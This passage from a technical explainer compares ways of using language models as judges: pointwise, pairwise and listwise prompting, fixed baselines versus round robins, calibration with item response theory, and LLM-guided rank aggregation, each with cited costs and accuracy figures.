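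| Licht and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 72B | Scoring political texts, three datasets | Pointwise with expected scores, pairwise | Spearman's correlation: pointwise 0.66–0.92, pairwise 0.56–0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | Ranking about seven answers, 842 requests | Pointwise with a checklist, pairwise without | Kendall's correlation: pointwise 0.572, pairwise 0.513 |
| Wen and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | Best of eight, 300 requests | Pointwise with a checklist, pairwise without | Requirements met: pointwise 85.1%, pairwise 85.4% |
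| Wang, Brahman and colleagues | 13 small open models | Best of four, 1,313 questions | All three | Accuracy: pointwise 17.3%, pairwise 19.7%, listwise 21.0% |

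## Which strategy judges use in practice, and how strategies are combined

Zheng and colleagues introduced the MT-Bench questions in 2023 and described both pairwise judging and pointwise judging, which they called single-answer grading. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, restate the 2023 paper's trade-off between the two. The number of pairwise comparisons grows with the square of the number of models. Pointwise grading takes less computation, but it can miss differences between two models and is less robust to a change of judge or prompt.

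Researchers still use the 2023 prompts. Radharapu and colleagues used both in their 2025 study of questions that divide people. With one prompt, the judge scores a single answer. With the other, it compares two answers and can call a tie. In both cases it considers helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth.

Evaluation suites handle the cost of comparing answers in different ways. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two popular chatbot benchmarks, compare every model with a single baseline. *SCAN* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which maps the strengths and weaknesses of 21 models, scores each answer separately but gives the judge some of the information a comparison would provide.

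For each question, several models first write answers. The judge compares the answers, lists the differences that matter as criteria, and divides 100 points of weight among the criteria. It then uses them to score a baseline answer. When it scores any other answer, the prompt includes the criteria, the baseline answer and the baseline's evaluation. The table shows the judges' accuracy with a plain pointwise prompt and with this method.

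| Judge | Plain pointwise | With criteria and a baseline |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.9% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 51.8% | 65.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.6% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.2% | 72.0% |

With DeepSeek-R1, the criteria raised accuracy to 64.7%, and the baseline answer added the other five points. The criteria helped most when the answers came from different models. When one model wrote all the answers, accuracy was 59.7%, slightly below the 61.3% that DeepSeek-R1 reached by writing criteria without comparing answers. Comparing eight drafts from one model may therefore be a poor way to produce criteria for judging those same drafts.

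The extra calls add little to the total for a large leaderboard. If one call produces the criteria and another scores the baseline, judging 21 models on a question takes about 23 calls, compared with 210 for a round robin. These counts exclude the calls that generate the answers.

### Comparison with one fixed baseline

In the fixed-baseline design, the judge compares each candidate with the same baseline answer, and a program ranks the candidates by the results. This takes n calls for n candidates, or 2n if the judge sees each pair in both orders. The judge never compares two candidates directly, so the ranking assumes that a candidate that beats the baseline is also better than one that loses to it.

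That assumption fails if the judge's preferences form a cycle. In the earlier example, the judge made one mistake, preferring Bandura to Skinner. Skinner correctly comes first when Pavlov is the baseline, but Bandura comes first when Skinner is the baseline, and Skinner comes last when Bandura is.

Xu and colleagues measured how much the choice of baseline matters on AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline. They ranked 20 chatbots 20 times, using each chatbot once as the baseline. Only 20% of the chatbots kept the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% held the same position in any two rankings.

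These changes didn't require cycles between chatbots, because small inconsistencies are enough to reorder closely matched models. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, so the two are level when GPT-4o is the baseline. When Claude 3 Opus is the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo ranks ahead, with a win rate of 72% to GPT-4o's 68%.

Adding a checklist to the prompt reduced cycles on individual questions only slightly. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning and allowing ties each made cycles more common.

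A round robin needs no baseline, but adding a twentieth chatbot takes 19 matches, each covering the whole set of questions. Xu and colleagues propose a tournament called SWIM, which uses the current Bradley–Terry scores to match a new chatbot with opponents near its level, much like a binary search. The twentieth chatbot then needs about five matches, and the resulting rankings agreed with human ones almost exactly as well as the round robin's did.

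### Choosing the baseline

Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran a larger test on Arena-Hard v2.0, which has 750 prompts. Five open models judged 22 chatbots in a full round robin, making 866,250 comparisons in total. The researchers then used each chatbot in turn as the only baseline. Each baseline requires one-eleventh as many comparisons as the round robin. The table gives Kendall's correlation with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena.

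| Judge | Round robin | Best baseline | Worst baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.495 | 0.562 | 0.371 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.514 | 0.581 | 0.371 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.419 | 0.505 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.429 | 0.505 | 0.276 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.333 | 0.410 | 0.229 |

The choice of baseline mattered at least as much as the choice of judge. Replacing the worst judge with the best raised the round robin's correlation by 0.18, while replacing the worst baseline with the best raised it by 0.18 to 0.31.

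With every judge, the best baseline beat the round robin, but this is probably partly luck, since it is the best of 22. A developer also wouldn't know in advance which baseline to pick, so an average baseline is a fairer comparison. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the baselines averaged a correlation of 0.480, close to the round robin's 0.495. On a benchmark of this size, the main benefit of a round robin therefore seems to be avoiding the risk of a bad baseline.

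The strongest and weakest chatbots made the worst baselines. OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22, beat every other chatbot on about 500 of the 750 prompts. If two chatbots both lose to o3, it is hard to tell which of them is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two chatbots if they get different verdicts against the baseline. Prompts were informative 45% of the time with o3 as the baseline, compared with 61% with the mid-ranked o3 Mini.

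Uninformative prompts, which don't separate the two chatbots being compared, make a benchmark effectively smaller. If one chatbot does better on 55% of the informative prompts, detecting this reliably takes 617 of them. That means about 1,010 prompts in total with o3 Mini as the baseline and 1,370 with o3, both more than Arena-Hard has. If the better chatbot leads on 60% of the informative prompts, a total of 251 prompts is enough with o3 Mini and 341 with o3.

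Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend choosing a baseline from the middle of the group and running a small trial before the full evaluation. With ten prompts and three or more chatbots, their estimates of how informative each baseline would be had a correlation above 0.86 with the full results. They also advise against using a baseline where it isn't needed. For three models, comparing every pair directly takes three comparisons per prompt, the same number as comparing each model with an outside baseline. To compare a new training method with existing ones, the newly trained model can serve as the baseline, as long as nobody draws conclusions about the other pairs.

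### Ranking systems and choosing answers

A judge can be good enough to rank whole systems over hundreds of questions, as a leaderboard does, but nearly useless for best-of-n selection, which picks one answer to one question.

Suppose system A writes slightly better answers than system B, and the judge prefers A's answer 55% of the time. A single verdict is only a little better than a coin flip, but over 750 independent questions, A has about a 99.7% chance of winning the majority, because mistakes in each direction mostly cancel out.

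Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were sometimes inconsistent on individual questions, but there were no cycles among the 20 chatbots when they averaged over all the questions. A few cycles appeared when they showed GPT-4 Turbo each pair only once, in a random order.

Averaging doesn't remove an error that always favors the same system. If a judge favors long answers, a system with longer answers gains an advantage on every question, and adding questions only makes the wrong result look more certain. On AlpacaEval, correcting for length raised the Spearman correlation with human rankings from 0.814 to 0.950. Switching from a fixed baseline to a round robin, without that correction, raised it only to 0.854. Someone running a leaderboard should probably correct for length before adding more comparisons.

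The fixed-baseline design also suits leaderboards better than answer selection. On Arena-Hard, a verdict has five levels: a clear or slight win, a tie, and a slight or clear loss. Verdicts on 750 questions add up to a fairly precise score, but verdicts on one question can divide eight drafts into at most five groups, and several drafts may well share the top group. The judge's probabilities can separate drafts within a group. *Precise Zero-Shot Pointwise Ranking with LLMs through Post-Aggregated Global Context Information* (2025) applies the fixed-baseline design to single search queries by comparing every candidate with one shared anchor text.

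Developers who need to choose a single answer can't average out judging errors over many questions, so they need more accurate judgments from the calls they make about each pool of candidates. They can get these by combining strategies.

### Screening first, then comparing the leaders

The simplest combination scores every candidate pointwise, keeps the top K and compares only those. *H2CE* (2026) uses this design to rank places such as restaurants in search results. It then compares every pair among the top K in both orders, which takes K(K − 1) comparisons, and ranks those K candidates by their overall record. H2CE uses models trained for this task, but a prompted judge could follow the same steps.

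The table shows the cost of scoring 20 answers of 300 tokens each, with a 200-token question and instructions, at the Claude Opus 5.5 price from the earlier bill.

| Answers compared | Calls, including screening | Input tokens | Input cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 26 | 14,800 | 6 cents |
| Top 5 | 40 | 26,000 | 10 cents |
| Top 10 | 110 | 82,000 | 33 cents |
| All 20, no screening | 380 | 304,000 | $1.22 |

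Comparing the top five costs about two and a half times as much as pointwise scoring alone and less than a tenth as much as the full round robin.

The first stage may remove the best answer. Pointwise judges produce many ties, and a fixed K can keep some tied drafts while dropping others. If three drafts share the top score and K is 2, the program has to drop one of them at random. It makes more sense to also keep any draft that ties with the Kth, or to keep every draft within a few points of the top score.

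This combination uses comparison on answers that pointwise scoring leaves tied or nearly tied, where comparison has the clearest advantage. A threshold can still be applied to the scores from the first stage.

### Training on comparisons, scoring alone

Developers can use comparisons to train a judge that doesn't need them afterward. *IRPM* trains a judge from data that shows only which of two answers people prefer. During training, the judge writes several evaluations of each answer, and the method compares the preferred answer's evaluations with the other's to develop a consistent scale. The trained judge scores each answer alone, so it needs only one call per answer.

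Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, use comparisons to teach a small judge a yes/no criterion, such as whether an answer contains a hallucination. Ordinary training examples differ in topic, length and style all at once, so they don't show the judge which difference determines the label. The researchers therefore create pairs of answers that differ as little as possible except in whether they meet the criterion:

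1. DeepSeek-V3.2 takes a labeled answer and writes a second answer to the same question that should get the opposite label.
2. DeepSeek-R1 compares the two in both orders. The pair goes into the training data only if both verdicts match the intended labels. Otherwise DeepSeek-V3.2 tries again, up to a fixed limit.
3. The small judge, Qwen3 8B, trains on the original single answers and on the pairs together.
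4. In use, the judge sees one answer at a time.

The researchers trained a separate version for each of six criteria. The table shows the average macro-F₁, a measure of accuracy that weights the "yes" and "no" labels equally.

| Judge | Average macro-F₁ |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 74.5 |
| Trained on pairs only | 75.9 |
| Merged from separate pointwise and pairwise judges | 86.6 |
| Trained on single answers only | 87.9 |
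| Trained on both together | 90.4 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary pointwise training. Adding pairs raised the score by another 2.5 points, with gains on all six criteria ranging from 1.0 point on safety leakage to 4.7 on hallucination. These gains come from both the extra synthetic answers and the pairwise format, and the table doesn't separate the two effects.

Training the judge only on pairs barely improved its assessment of single answers. Merging did worse than pointwise training here, although earlier work with separately collected pairs had found merging better than joint training. Zangooei and colleagues argue that the results differ because their pairs come from the same questions as the single answers, so the two kinds of training change the model in compatible ways.

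The trained judge also outscored much larger models that had no training on these criteria. Gemini 3.6 Flash averaged 78.6 and GPT-5.6 averaged 76.1. The gap mostly shows the value of training on the exact criterion, since a general model can't infer exactly where the cutoff is in each dataset. Both larger models scored higher on checking tool parameters, at 92.0 and 91.2 against the small judge's 89.9.

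All the extra computation happens before the judge goes into use. Each training pair takes at least one call to write and two to check, while each later judgment takes a single call, as before. The judge outputs only yes or no, which suits a program that must decide whether an agent's next step is acceptable. A developer choosing among eight drafts would need another method as well, because many of the drafts would get a yes.

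### Putting relative scores on a shared scale

Comparing candidates with each other separates close ones, but the resulting scores are meaningful only within that pool. Pointwise scores are coarser but can be compared across questions. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) combines the two to create relevance labels for search benchmarks. It uses a tournament to order the candidates within each pool and a set of yes/no questions to set the scale.

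The tournament uses listwise prompts. The judge sees ten documents at a time and gives each a score from −5 to 5. The program keeps only the differences between scores in the same prompt, converts them into preferences, and fits the Bradley–Terry model to the preferences from many overlapping lists. It fills later lists mainly with documents whose order is still uncertain, especially those near the top of the ranking.

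In the second stage, the judge answers five yes/no questions about each document: whether it is on topic, has useful information, discusses the specific subject of the query, answers the query directly, and covers it in depth. The prompt again contains ten documents, but the judge assesses each against these fixed criteria.

A method from educational testing, item response theory, then connects the two stages. It scores test-takers on one scale according to which shared questions they get right. Here the documents are the test-takers and the five criteria are the test. For each query, the program finds a positive number τ and an offset α that convert the tournament scores:

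calibrated score = τ × tournament score + α

The chance that a document meets criterion c is then:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(calibrated score − β)))

Here β is the difficulty of the criterion, and γ is how sharply it separates good documents from bad ones. Both are the same for every query. For the criterion "answers the query directly", the fitted values were β = 0.71 and γ = 1.16.

Suppose the best document for each of two queries has a tournament score of 2, and τ is 1 for both. The first query has many good documents and an offset of 0, so its best document keeps a score of 2 and has an 82% chance of answering the query directly. The second query has mostly poor documents and an offset of −4, so its best document's score drops to −2 and its chance is 4%. The order within each query stays the same because τ is positive.

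To test the scale, 46 paid annotators with degrees in the relevant subjects gave 7,080 grades to 2,268 documents without seeing any scores. The main judge was Qwen3.5 397B, an open model from early 2026. Across queries, the Spearman correlation between the average tournament score and the average human grade was 0.538 before calibration and 0.795 after.

The scores for individual documents improved too. In each of three groups of datasets, their correlation with human grades rose from 0.64–0.69 to 0.75–0.83. The improved scores predicted human grades about as well as one panel of annotators predicted another's. The annotators' questions resembled the judge's criteria, which probably helped.

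The yes/no questions alone detected differences between search systems about as well as the full method, but they left many documents tied. Three other language models compared the top ten documents from each, and chose the full method's list in 81–99% of the cases where they picked one.

For a pool of 150 documents, the full version uses 216 tournament calls and 100 calls for the yes/no questions. The judge reads each document about 21 times, compared with once in pointwise scoring. Another test, which averaged 287 passages per query and used the smaller Qwen3.6 27B as the judge, cost $3.72 per query.

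Schmidt and colleagues also recalculated the results with fewer judgments. Keeping half the judgments lowered the cost to $1.87 per query, and the ranking of 18 search systems had a Kendall correlation of 0.987 with the original. Keeping 35% lowered the cost to $1.33, with a correlation of 0.969. The ranking therefore changed little with fewer judgments, but these correlations don't measure whether it was correct.

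This many calls is reasonable for a benchmark, because the labels are collected only once and can then be used to test any number of search systems. It would be hard to justify for a live search. Adding a document also requires more calls and a new fit, which can shift the existing scores.

The same idea could help the quiz writer who wants to know whether Skinner is more tempting than a wrong answer in chemistry. The yes/no questions might ask whether a name belongs to the right field, and whether a student who had done the reading would still hesitate over it. With only 20 short answers per question, a few shuffled lists and one set of yes/no answers would take little compute. The five criteria designed for search wouldn't transfer directly, though, and the new ones would need to be checked against student data.

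### Comparing only where cheap rankers disagree

A search engine often has several rankers that need little compute, such as keyword matching and models that compare the meaning of texts. When they all put two documents in the same order, comparing the pair with a language model may add little. LLM-IRA, the method Mai, Gauch and Nkhata (2026) describe in *Quantum-Inspired Pairwise Ranking Aggregation via Active LLM Feedback*, therefore uses a language model only for pairs that the rankers order differently.

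It starts with 100 documents and three equally weighted rankers. From the top 40 in the combined ranking, it selects the three pairs with the most disagreement and has the judge compare the answers in each pair. It ignores verdicts in which the judge's probabilities for the two answers are too close. It uses the remaining verdicts to update the rankers' weights, then repeats the process.

Suppose the judge prefers document A to document B. The method converts each ranker's scores into a probability p that A is better, and gives the ranker a reward of 2p − 1. Rankers that gave A probabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 get rewards of 0.4, 0 and −0.2. The method then sets each weight in proportion to e^(β × reward), where β controls how strongly it favors the best ranker. With β = 1, the weights are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. With β = 3, they are 0.68, 0.21 and 0.11.

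The higher setting worked better, perhaps because the method rescales every ranker's scores to between 0 and 1 before calculating the probabilities. This means p can't go above 0.73 however confident the ranker is, so with β = 1 even a ranker that is always right gains weight slowly.

The table compares the NDCG@10 of three ways of combining the same rankers, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The second column shows the best of seven standard formulas that use no language model. The third shows logistic regression trained on the same verdicts that LLM-IRA collects.

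| Dataset | No judge | Logistic regression | LLM-IRA, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-DL 2019 | 0.696 | 0.710 | 0.705 |
| TREC-DL 2020 | 0.652 | 0.670 | 0.677 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.801 | 0.820 | 0.806 |
| SciFact | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.737 |
| DBpedia | 0.433 | 0.432 | 0.443 |
| NFCorpus | 0.377 | 0.367 | 0.380 |

LLM-IRA beat the best standard formula on every dataset, significantly on three, but the gains were only 0.003 to 0.024. Logistic regression did better on two datasets, so the benefit may come as much from the choice of pairs as from the quantum-inspired formula.

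The method used about 25 to 30 calls per query, and most of them may be unnecessary. On the two TREC-DL datasets, it already outperformed the best standard formula after five calls. On the 2019 data, further calls hardly changed the result.

Mai and colleagues also compared the cost of LLM-IRA with that of methods in which a language model does the reranking. All of these used the small model FLAN-T5-Large on TREC-DL 2019, and LLM-IRA combined two rankers instead of three.

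| Method | NDCG@10 | Calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-IRA | 0.664 | 27 | 6,003 |
| Setwise, heapsort | 0.669 | 125 | 40,450 |
| PRP-Graph (pairwise) | 0.658 | 483 | 221,782 |

LLM-IRA was almost as accurate as setwise heapsort and used 15% as many tokens. But much of its accuracy came from the low-compute rankers. In the previous table, a standard formula that combined three of them scored 0.696 on the same dataset without calling a language model. A stronger judge than FLAN-T5-Large would probably give the reranking methods a larger advantage.

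The final ranking is a weighted sum of the lightweight rankers' scores. The judge can increase one ranker's weight, but it can't raise a document that they all score too low. Such a document may never reach the judge, because the rankers' scores for it agree. A developer who wanted to use this method on eight draft replies would first need some lightweight scorers, such as small pointwise judges, and those might all be biased toward the longest draft.
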